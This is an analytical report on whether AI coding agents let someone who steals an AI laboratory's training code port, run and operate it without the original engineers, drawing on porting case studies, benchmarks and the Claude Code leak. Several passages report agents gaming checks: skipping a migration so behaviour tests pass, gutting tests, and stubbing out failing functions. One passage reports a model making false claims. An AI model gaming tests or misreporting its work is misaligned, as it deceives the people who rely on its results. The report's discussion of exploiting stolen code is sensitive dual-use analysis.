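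A thief who plans to develop the system for years will face problems that nobody anticipated. Naur would have said that such a thief needs people who hold a theory of the program. But an agent might be able to work out the relevant part each time from the code and its own notes, so that no person has to remember it. The experiments can't settle this because each lasted a few hours at most. Qiao and colleagues cite a longer study of projects that adopted an AI coding tool, where the gain in speed lasted only two months but the code stayed more complex. That study is from 2025, and current agents may be better at keeping code simple.

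Whether learning the system is worthwhile depends on how many changes the thief will make and what a mistake costs. Let F be the cost of learning the system. Let a be the average cost of a change, including any repairs, when the engineer understands the system, and b the cost when the engineer doesn't. Both engineers have the same agent. Learning pays for itself once the number of changes, n, is large enough:

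n > F / (b − a)

Suppose learning a codebase takes 200 hours, or $30,000 at $150 an hour. If a change takes 4 hours for someone who understands the code and 6 for someone who doesn't, learning it saves $300 per change and pays for itself after 100 changes. A thief who needs only ten changes would spend less by not learning it. If a better assistant cuts the 6 hours to 5, learning the codebase pays for itself only after 200 changes.

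The answer is very different for code that controls large training runs. In the earlier example, a wasted day on 10,000 chips cost $480,000. If an engineer who doesn't understand the system wastes one extra day for every 100 changes, that adds $4,800 to the average change. This raises the difference to $5,100, so an engineer recovers the cost of learning the system after only six changes. A better agent helps only if it prevents the wasted days, and errors in training code often go unnoticed.

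A thief could have agents maintain the code that displays results or moves files, where mistakes soon show, while one or two engineers study the code that filters the data and divides the model among chips. Those engineers would need to read the code and test their own explanations of it, using the agent mainly to answer questions. In Anthropic's experiment, the people who worked this way were only about three minutes faster than those with no assistant.

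## How well agents port, install and debug other people's code

An agent can do a lot of work without an engineer who understands the code if it can reliably check its results. It usually can when porting, because it can compare the port's behavior with the original program's.

### How an agent ports a program

The agent usually starts with a part of the program that doesn't depend on unported code. It runs that part on many inputs and records the outputs. It then translates the part, runs the translation on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The first difference shows roughly where the mistake is. The agent fixes it and compares again until no differences remain. It then moves on to the parts that depend on the finished one, and at the end it compares the two whole programs.

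The agent checks its work against the recorded outputs, so it will find only the mistakes that those outputs expose. One example involves leaky ReLU, an operation in many neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. TensorFlow, Google's older framework for building AI models, multiplies negative numbers by 0.3 unless the programmer chooses another value. The equivalent function in JAX, Google's newer framework, multiplies them by 0.01. If an agent translates the call but doesn't set the value to 0.3, an input of −5 gives −0.05 instead of −1.5. The model still trains without crashing, and tests that use only positive inputs still pass, so the agent has no reason to look again unless a test includes a negative input such as −5.

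Even a large test suite can miss rare mistakes. If a mistake affects one input in 10,000, a suite of 6,500 random inputs misses it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^6,500, or about 52%. With 60,000 inputs, the probability falls to about 0.25%. Programmers aim real tests at cases they expect to fail rather than choosing inputs at random, but this leaves the cases nobody expected untested.

If the stolen code has few tests, the thief can have an agent write more. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) cites earlier research on two ways this goes wrong: a model may treat a faulty program's output as correct, or delete a test's contents to make it pass. Treating faulty output as correct is a problem if the agent bases the tests on its own port, but not if it records the original's outputs, because a port is supposed to copy the original, faults included.

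### Two ports that people now use

In early 2026 Ladybird, a project to build a new web browser, ported part of its JavaScript engine from the programming language C++ to Rust. Its founder, Kling (2026), reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the port produced about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, and would have taken several months by hand. Kling decided what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts.

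This part of the engine turns JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that the browser carries out. Kling required the new version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old one, which is an unusually strict test. It did so on 52,898 tests from a public JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript they processed. Ladybird (2026) soon made the new version the default on all platforms.

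A much larger port followed in May. Bun, which Anthropic has owned since December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript software, including Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes porting Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised about 64 agents at the busiest times, many of them running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

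Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Sumner then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes in it. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. At one point, for example, the agents had to make the code compile, so they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones.

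Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. They make more than a million checks, and the port passed all of them before Sumner merged it. It still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. One came from a line that added a file to a list while checking the result. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the file was added only in the developers' debugging version.

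Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same test suite had missed many bugs in the original, and asked why anyone should trust it to catch the mistakes in a million new lines. The 19 regressions partly support his objection. Neither side is neutral, since Kelley had fallen out with Sumner and Sumner works for Anthropic. But Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation. Bun has since released the port in version 1.4. With so many people using it, serious faults would probably have been noticed.

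The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which comes to $864,000 at the earlier rate of $24,000 per person-month. On that estimate, the agents cut the cost by about 80%, not counting Sumner's own time.

The leader of each port knew the original code extremely well, and a thief would not. An agent could write a porting guide from stolen code, but someone who didn't know the code would be less likely to notice a bad entry in the guide.

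### Google's migrations

Google has used language models for several large migrations of its own code. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on an early case in which three developers completed 39 migrations in a year and a model generated 74% of the 595 code changes.

Google is also adapting its software to run on Arm processors as well as x86. In *At Google, the future is multiarch*, a post updated in December 2026, Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) report that about 60,000 packages have been adapted so far. The engineers spent most of their time on tests that fitted the old machines too closely, complicated build systems and production settings, which one engineer called "configs and boring stuff", rather than on differences between the processors, as they had expected. Newer models raised the agent's success rate at fixing broken tests from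 30% to 73.5%. A thief's machines and settings would differ from the owner's in many of the same ways, so the thief should expect much of this work too.

Migrating YouTube's recommendation and prediction models from TensorFlow to JAX is closer to porting an AI laboratory's code. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a system for doing this, in which one agent plans the work, another assigns it in small pieces and a third writes the code. For one model, an expert needed about 2 hours to review and fix the result, compared with 16 hours to migrate it by hand. For a larger model, the time fell from 32 hours to 5. These figures cover only two models, and Google had not yet deployed many of the migrated models, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

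Local knowledge helped the agents a lot. Nikolov and colleagues used an AI judge to compare six other migrated models with lists of the parts each needed. The agents produced 59% of the parts on average without a YouTube-specific guide and 78% with one. Gemini, Google's AI, had written the guide from just two models that people had already migrated. A thief could write a similar guide if the stolen repository contained code in both frameworks, but many won't.

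A perfect score on these lists would show only that the parts were present, because the judge didn't compare the old and new models' numbers. Nikolov and colleagues found that setting up such a comparison could be as hard as the migration itself. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, describe a stricter check for individual layers, in which the system searches for the input that makes the old and new versions' outputs differ most. This search could find the leaky ReLU mistake even if nobody had thought to test negative numbers.

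### Tests of whole-repository ports

Agents do much worse when they have to port a repository without human guidance and the port must behave exactly like the original. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 open-source repositories and told them to replace the programming language, framework, platform or build tools. The agents had 6 to 30 hours per task and could run the original for comparison.

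The researchers first had a model check that the port no longer used the old technology, because an agent could otherwise pass every behaviour test by returning the original program. In 30 runs, the agent preserved the program's behaviour by skipping the migration. The port then had to match the original's recorded outputs on thousands of hidden checks. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find a case where the port and the original behaved differently.

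Only 28 of the 520 runs (5.4%) passed all three stages. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed all of them. With about 6,500 checks per task, a port that passes 99% still fails about 65. The six agents then found differences in 60 of the 88 ports that passed every check. Changes of programming language were especially hard, averaging 5.6 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for changes of build tools.

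The Bun port would probably have failed the final stage too, because its 19 regressions are the kind of difference those agents looked for. A thief can often tolerate such faults and fix them as they appear. Stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have also come out since the test.

*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to porting a training codebase. In each of its 63 tasks, an agent must port a repository from PyTorch to JAX, and 45 of the repositories are for fine-tuning a model. PyTorch programs usually keep a model's parameters inside objects, while JAX functions receive them as inputs, so the agent has to reorganise the program as well as translate it. Each agent had three hours and one Nvidia H100 chip.

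The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely both individual calculations and whole training or serving runs match. The researchers' own ports averaged 0.980. The best standard agent, Claude Opus 5 in a harness called OpenCode, averaged 0.676. It scored 0.807 on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but 0.597 on PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. This weakness could matter to a thief because reinforcement learning is an important part of how AI laboratories train their models.

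More time did not necessarily help. When the researchers let the OpenCode agent continue for a second round, its average fell to 0.628, and 22 of the 63 ports got worse. With a harness that made the agent repeatedly compare its port with the running original, the average rose from 0.632 in the first round to 0.706 in the second, and only two ports got worse. A thief who can get the original to run therefore has a much better chance of porting it correctly.

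### Installing and running research code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code. At the hardest level, an agent receives the code, the data and a short introduction, but no setup script. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

Scores on CORE-Bench were low at first. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 at 33.3%, GPT-5 at 26.7% and DeepSeek R1 at 6.7%, all with the benchmark's own harness. Claude Opus 4.5 then did so well in Claude Code that the organisers published a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

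Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors and closed shortcuts in the tasks, and agents still did very well. On the new set of 39 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in one harness, and several other agents scored 97.4%. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but only 51% in the benchmark's own harness, so some of the low scores from 2025 may reflect a poor harness more than a weak model.

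The researchers sorted 56 of the remaining failures by cause. In 18 cases, the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. In 14, it ran out of time while trying one unsuccessful fix after another. It gave up in seven cases and couldn't install a necessary package in six. The other 11 had various causes, such as misreading a chart or rounding a number wrongly.

Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 68% when they rewrote the program from scratch. In one task, GPT-5.4 couldn't install a package because of version conflicts, so it wrote a small substitute containing the one part the program needed and got the right answer. In another harness, the same model ran that program successfully but reported the wrong one of its four results.

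A thief can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to identify such mistakes. In repeated tests, agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Attempts without AI took about 2.1 times as long as those with an agent, and five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. The researchers had no independent answers to check the results against, so they measured speed but not accuracy.

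CORE-Bench is probably easier than getting stolen code to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench's tasks come from Code Ocean, a site for sharing research code, and therefore favour projects that already run elsewhere. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, a test on biomedical research, Claude Code reproduced 20 of 33 papers. Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as those with restricted access.

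### What this means for a stolen training codebase

A stolen training codebase is much like those restricted papers. It will fail as soon as it needs an internal service, dataset or credential that the thief doesn't have. An agent can often replace a missing service, because the code that calls it shows what it must accept and return. The agent can write a substitute, as GPT-5.4 did for the missing package, or adapt a public tool that does the same job, and neither needs the owner's credentials. But the agent can't learn from the code what was in a missing dataset, so the thief has to find other data, and the results will differ from the owner's even if the code works perfectly.

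Once the original code runs on a few chips, an agent can check a port against it. The agent can give both versions the same starting parameters and the same text, then compare their predictions, loss and parameter updates over the first hundred steps. The stolen unit tests, which check small parts of the program, help with components such as the data loader. A thief may be able to test individual parts almost as well as the owner can.

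These cheap checks miss faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together or after weeks of training. The most important check is whether a large training run produces a good model, and it is slow and expensive. Bun's tests ran on 135 builds before the port was ready. The same number of one-day training runs on 1,000 chips would cost about $6.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would take more than four months if done one after another. A thief can afford only a few such runs, so the agent gets far fewer chances to find and fix its mistakes.

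The results are also harder to interpret. Kling could treat any difference between the old and new bytecode as a mistake, but frameworks do the same calculation slightly differently. Even a correct port may gradually drift from the original during training, so someone has to decide how much difference to accept. A mistake that makes the model 1% worse may fall within that margin. The owner's logs of earlier runs would help with that decision, but the thief doesn't have them.

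Code tuned to particular chips is also hard for agents to port, because it rarely has a direct equivalent in another framework and an agent may have to rewrite it from scratch.

The port itself would be cheap compared with training. The $165,000 for Bun would pay for about eight hours of the 10,000-chip training run in the earlier example, so the price won't deter a thief who can afford frontier-scale training. But a mistake in the port could waste far more money than the port cost. A thief with the same kind of chips as the owner can avoid much of this risk by changing the stolen code as little as possible.

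## Whether AI can supply the judgment that frontier-scale training needs

Keeping a frontier-scale training run going takes many decisions, each affecting thousands of expensive chips. Software already makes most of the routine ones, and a thief can steal that software. AI models can now direct small experiments more efficiently than experts, but there is much less evidence that they can make the judgments a full-size run requires.

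### What goes wrong during a large run

Meta published a logbook of its work on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model released in 2022. Over about two months on 992 chips, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss rose sharply and didn't come back down, they returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate.

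Larger runs fail more often. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that Meta trained the biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips over 54 days, with an interruption every 2.78 hours on average. That comes to about 466 interruptions, and Meta reported that only three of them needed much manual work.

Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, deals with such failures. Its 778,135 training jobs had about 55,000 incidents in three months. About 72% of these came with an error message or another clear sign, and finding the cause usually took between 2 and 15 minutes. Another 17% were deliberate stops to change the code or data. In the remaining 11%, the job stopped making progress, slowed down or began producing values that weren't numbers, without any indication of the cause.

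Some chips make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error. The machines in a training run combine their results at every step, so one wrong result can spread to all of them, and its source is then hard to find. ByteDance once spent more than eight hours testing machines to find the faulty ones. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of the faults it should.

A sudden rise in the loss, known as a loss spike, can come from a batch of strange text, and training may then recover by itself. But a spike can also be the first sign of a faulty chip, a bug or a learning rate that is too high. The engineers have to decide whether to wait or go back to a saved copy of the model. If they go back, they also have to decide what to change, since the same data and settings could cause the same spike again.

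Suppose that going back now would throw away R hours of training, and that the engineers would have to wait W hours to learn whether the run will recover. Let p be the probability that it will. Going back costs R hours. Waiting costs nothing if the run recovers and R + W hours if it doesn't, so waiting is cheaper on average when

(1 − p)(R + W) < R, or p > W / (R + W)

If the last good copy is two hours old and the engineers need six hours to be sure whether the run will recover, waiting makes more sense than restarting from that copy only if the chance of recovery is above 75%. On 10,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, waiting six hours for a run that doesn't recover costs $120,000. Estimating that chance takes experience. The owner can look up how similar loss spikes ended in earlier runs, but the thief probably doesn't have those logs.

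Engineers also have to choose settings they can't test at full size, because a full-size test would be the run itself. They test on small models and extrapolate, which can mislead them. The SmolLM3 setting, for example, made no difference in a small test but mattered once the sequences became long. Wan and colleagues found that ways of dividing a model among chips that worked well in small tests were often poor choices at large scale, and that some bugs appeared only there. ByteDance therefore kept improving its code while its models were training. By the end, one run was using its chips 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start, and another 1.58 times. A thief who copied the code early in such a run would miss most of that gain.

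### How much of this work the code already does

ByteDance has automated most of the repairs with a system called ByteRobust. It checks the machines every few seconds and detects an overheating chip within 10 seconds. If the signs clearly point to one machine, it replaces that machine with a spare. Otherwise it stops the run and tests the hardware. If every test passes, it restarts the run in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, it undoes the latest changes to the code.

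If that doesn't help either, ByteRobust looks for a machine that is making silent mistakes. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system splits them into six groups of four neighbours, and each group repeats a smaller version of the training job. Only the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong. The system then forms six new groups by taking every sixth machine, and only the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so the system removes it. In 19 very large jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed this last step.

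Wan and colleagues list how ByteRobust dealt with every incident in two runs on 9,600 chips.

| What ByteRobust did | Model with over 70 billion parameters, three months | Model with over 200 billion parameters, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a machine it had identified | 128 | 71 |
| Removed a group of machines that probably included the faulty one | 15 | 9 |
| Undid a change to the code | 12 | 14 |
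| Installed an update that engineers had requested | 20 | 31 |

Up to 97% of the time on these runs went into productive training. At $2 per chip-hour, 9,600 chips cost $19,200 an hour. If each of the 155 failures in the longer run had taken one more hour to fix, ByteDance would have lost about $3 million.

All of this is in about 40,000 lines of code, so someone who stole a similar system from an AI laboratory would also get much of the laboratory's operating experience. Even some of the engineers' judgment is in the rules. For example, ByteRobust treats a fivefold jump in the loss as a sign of a fault, but tolerates a first network alert because many network problems fix themselves. An agent could explain such rules to the thief and help adapt them to other machines. But ByteRobust depends on an internal scheduler and database, which a thief would have to replace. It also uses past failure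 rates to set the number of spare machines to keep ready. A thief would have to collect those rates from scratch, but with a failure every few hours, that wouldn't take long.

The larger model in the table used custom code to make its more complicated design efficient. Installing or undoing code updates accounted for 36% of its incidents, compared with 18% for the smaller model. Unlike replacing a machine, fixing a faulty update requires knowledge of the code. ByteRobust only undoes the update so that training can continue, and the team that wrote the update then looks for the mistake. A thief who needs the update to work would have to find the mistake without that team.

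ByteRobust also leaves the harder decisions about the model to engineers. It can detect a large spike, but they decide whether to skip a batch of data or change the learning rate. When the loss became NaN ("not a number"), recovery took 71 minutes on average, compared with about a minute and a half for the most common chip errors. A check for sudden jumps would have missed the fault in SmolLM3, because the loss looked normal for a trillion tokens.

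### What AI does in the laboratories' own training

Language models can do some of the diagnosis that fixed rules can't. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system that uses a language model to read the logs after a failure, although this helps less when the failure leaves little in the logs.

OpenAI now relies much more heavily on agents. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff find that agents are very good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical support from other teams.

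This is close to what a thief needs, because the agents answer questions that researchers used to ask the people who run the systems. But OpenAI's agents work inside the company, where they can presumably consult logs, internal documents and a working copy of each system. A thief's agent would have only the repository and whatever the thief could get running.

Monitoring runs was among the uses of agents that grew most at OpenAI between January and August 2026. But high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up or pause. Researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A thief's engineers would have to step in too, but they wouldn't know the system as well.

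Anthropic similarly writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of its own AI development to AI systems, but that these systems can't yet develop their own successors without people.

The companies that sell these models have an interest in describing them as capable, so an outside check is useful. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

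The speed-up came mainly from AI that assisted researchers. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This is good evidence that AI helps with training at the largest scale, but weaker evidence that it could replace experienced colleagues, because everyone it helped there had them.

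Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes a rival could benefit from that information even without the code.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research judgment separately from programming skill. They define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark, *TasteVal*, supplies the problems, so it tests only the other two abilities. Its eight open-ended tasks include selecting training text, training small language models from scratch and fine-tuning existing ones.

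They keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers in training, but they published one that they didn't use. The task is to choose the best 500 million tokens to train on from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the chosen text, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in all nine languages. In their example, the first experiment sets a baseline by giving every language an equal share of unfiltered text. Later experiments might remove menus and spam, or give a larger share to the languages with the highest loss.

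The model under test describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, then reports the results without giving advice. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

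They measured how efficiently a model used the chip:

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores, and C is the number of chip-hours each needed to reach it. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, M is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 2.3 and a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the human experts, because the researchers averaged the model's attempts but used only the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

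GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 5 months. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models match the experts much sooner, but they haven't pulled ahead to the same degree by the end of the 40 hours. This progress is more useful to a thief who wants to match the owner's results than to one who wants to surpass them.

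Suppose a thief needs $10 million of expert-directed experiments to adapt a stolen recipe to different chips and data. If an AI model made that work 2.3 times as efficient, the same progress would cost about $4.3 million. The owner can use the same model but has less to save, because the owner has already done many of these experiments, so author-dependence falls.

### Weaknesses that matter more in a large run

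Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Mistaking luck for progress wastes a few hours on one chip, but on thousands of chips an AI might change a setting for no good reason and lack the budget for a second run to check.

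Fable 5.1 also rarely cancelled an experiment because the idea wasn't working, and usually did so only when it found a bug. The models asked fewer questions than people did during experiments. Every expert asked about the coding agent's progress, typically 28 times, while 31% of the models' attempts included no such question. A person supervising a long run has to keep watching it and sometimes abandon a plan halfway.

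These habits may be easy to change. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep working between experiments instead of waiting. Before an experiment, it often wrote down what score it expected and what would make it stop. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although chance could explain the gain in efficiency.

None of the 540 AI solutions examined contained a component new to the research literature. Most combined or adjusted known methods, as did the experts' solutions. This limit matters less to a thief, who has already stolen the owner's new ideas and needs to make them work.

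### Reproducing and finding training improvements

To use a single stolen idea, a thief has to reproduce its improvement in another training program. Zhao and colleagues found that AI agents struggled to do this, but the agents used models that are now very old, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than 3 minutes by May 2025.

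In more recent tests on the speedrun, agents get no hints and try to find new improvements. By April 2026, four of the official records belonged to AI agents, according to METR (2026).

In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of speeding up the training program with agents and with people. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,400, to make the program 1% faster. METR then gave agents a recent record of about 86 seconds to improve on, and estimated the budget at which hiring people would produce a larger gain. For the models it tested, that budget was between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements and treated random variation as progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training faster, but their progress slowed as they spent more.

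The limit is probably higher now. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unassisted attempts by 18 models at a related optimizer contest. Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 2,726, probably counted in training steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 3,018. Prime Intellect rates these results as 81.7% and 39.4% of the way to a target, which implies a starting point of 3,290 and a target of 2,600. Fable 5 got about twice as far as Opus 4.8, which was one of the best models in METR's test. An agent that finds such improvements by itself could probably reproduce many of them from a good description, and even more easily from the owner's working code.

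### From one chip to thousands

A TasteVal attempt uses 40 chip-hours, while a run on 10,000 chips for 60 days uses 14.4 million, or 360,000 times as many. Skill at the small scale helps at the large scale only if the same choices work well at both.

Results from small experiments often hold at full scale, as with the optimizer Muon. Laboratories choose most of their settings this way because testing them at full scale is too expensive, so someone who directs the small experiments better should also make better choices for the full run. A thief also starts with settings the owner has already used at full scale, and perhaps with the owner's rules for adjusting them as a model grows. The AI agent would then have to judge only the changes that the thief's own chips and data require.

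But TasteVal's tasks give quick, clear feedback. Scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes, and a better score nearly always means a better result. METR points out that developers may not learn whether a new training method helps a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure how much the models depend on such feedback. In four of the tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who also lacked it. Opus 5.0 also responded sensibly by building its own tests from public data.

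Choosing a setting that nobody can test at full size means predicting the result of an experiment without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and scores of earlier ones. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple guess (that the score would stay the same) and the smallest errors that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models won't close 90% of that gap until around October 2030, which is slow compared with a doubling every three months. The earlier experiments were also the same size as the ones the models predicted, and predicting a run 360,000 times larger is presumably much harder.

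AI may also be worse than people at deciding which projects deserve computing power. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing. Those researchers may be wrong, and AI safety research is a different field from model training, but the test covers the choice of problems, which TasteVal leaves out.

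The evidence from small experiments is therefore convincing for questions that can be tested with little compute, such as which learning rate suits a new optimizer or which documents to filter out. It is weak for decisions in the middle of a large run, where each problem comes up once and a model can't try both answers. Models have been useful in that setting at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the people there could correct them.

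A thief can reduce the risk of the large run by doing smaller ones first. If the full run costs $28.8 million, a run with a hundredth of the computing and another with a tenth would add about $3.2 million, or 11%. The smaller runs would expose many faults at lower cost and give the agent logs to compare with the full run. They would also take weeks, and some faults would still appear only at full scale.

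A rival laboratory that already trains large models can leave those remaining decisions to its own engineers. A thief without such engineers could leave the decisions to an AI agent, but would risk the cost of a full-size run on judgment that TasteVal has tested on only one chip.

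## What has been done with leaked and stolen code

Leaks and thefts can show what people actually do with unfamiliar code, which benchmarks of assistants' abilities don't measure. Thieves have good reason to keep quiet about their results, so the best-documented case is one in which Anthropic accidentally published its own code.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, announced that anyone who downloaded Claude Code could get its source code. Companies usually ship such programs in a compressed form that people can barely read. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code to the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage.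 The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data had leaked. It was the second such leak in just over a year. Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, cites a report that a known bug in Bun was the likely cause, but according to Engineer's Codex, Boris Cherny called it plain developer error.

Anthropic withdrew the package, but the code had already spread. GitHub users starred (bookmarked) the main copy 84,000 times and copied it 82,000 times. After Anthropic sent copyright notices, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. EM360Tech cites a report that the notices also affected legitimate copies of one of Anthropic's own public repositories.

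The leaked product code contained the harness, including its tools, memory and permission checks, but not the model's parameters or training code. Kilo cites an estimate that only 1.6% of the lines dealt directly with the model. A rival could therefore learn a lot about building a coding agent but almost nothing about how Anthropic filters data or trains its models.

Outsiders could also have learned much of this without the leak. Anyone could run Claude Code and watch what it did, and Axios notes that developers had already reverse-engineered it. Engineer's Codex points out that many of its instructions to the model had always been readable in the public package. On the third view, code like this is hardly worth the effort of stealing.

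The archive contained some information that a rival could not have learned by watching the product. The code had switches for 44 features, including an agent that would keep working in the background while the user was away. The files also recorded that version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Axios considered the product plans the main news, but such plans lose their value as the features come out.

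### How much of Claude Code the port reproduced

Within hours, a developer called Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to port the leaked program to Python and published the result as claw-code. It gained 50,000 stars in about two hours. Kilo reported that Jin had rewritten the entire codebase, and *When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI* put the rewriting time at two hours, perhaps through confusion with the time it took to gain the stars.

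*Rewriting Project Claw Code*, the introduction Jin wrote as instructkr (2026), supports a much smaller claim. Jin describes waking at 4 a.m., porting "the core features" and publishing them before sunrise. The introduction lists eight Python files. Two describe the original's commands and tools, and most of the others define data structures or summarise the state of the port. A user could print these summaries, run the tests or compare the port with the original. None of the listed commands gives a task to a model or edits a file, which is what a coding agent is for. Jin acknowledged that the port had fewer working parts than the original and could not yet replace it.

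On the first night, Codex produced something closer to an inventory of Claude Code than a copy. An inventory of half a million lines still helps a stranger find and understand the code faster, but it is weak evidence of how fast an agent can port a program that size.

Jin and a few others began a second port, in Rust. The project's *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026), dated 1 April, lists a working core that could hold a conversation with a model, keep track of a session and offer the model 19 tools. The rest was "materially behind" the original, and plugins were effectively missing. The port could read a user's hooks, which are commands set to run automatically at certain moments, but it didn't run them.

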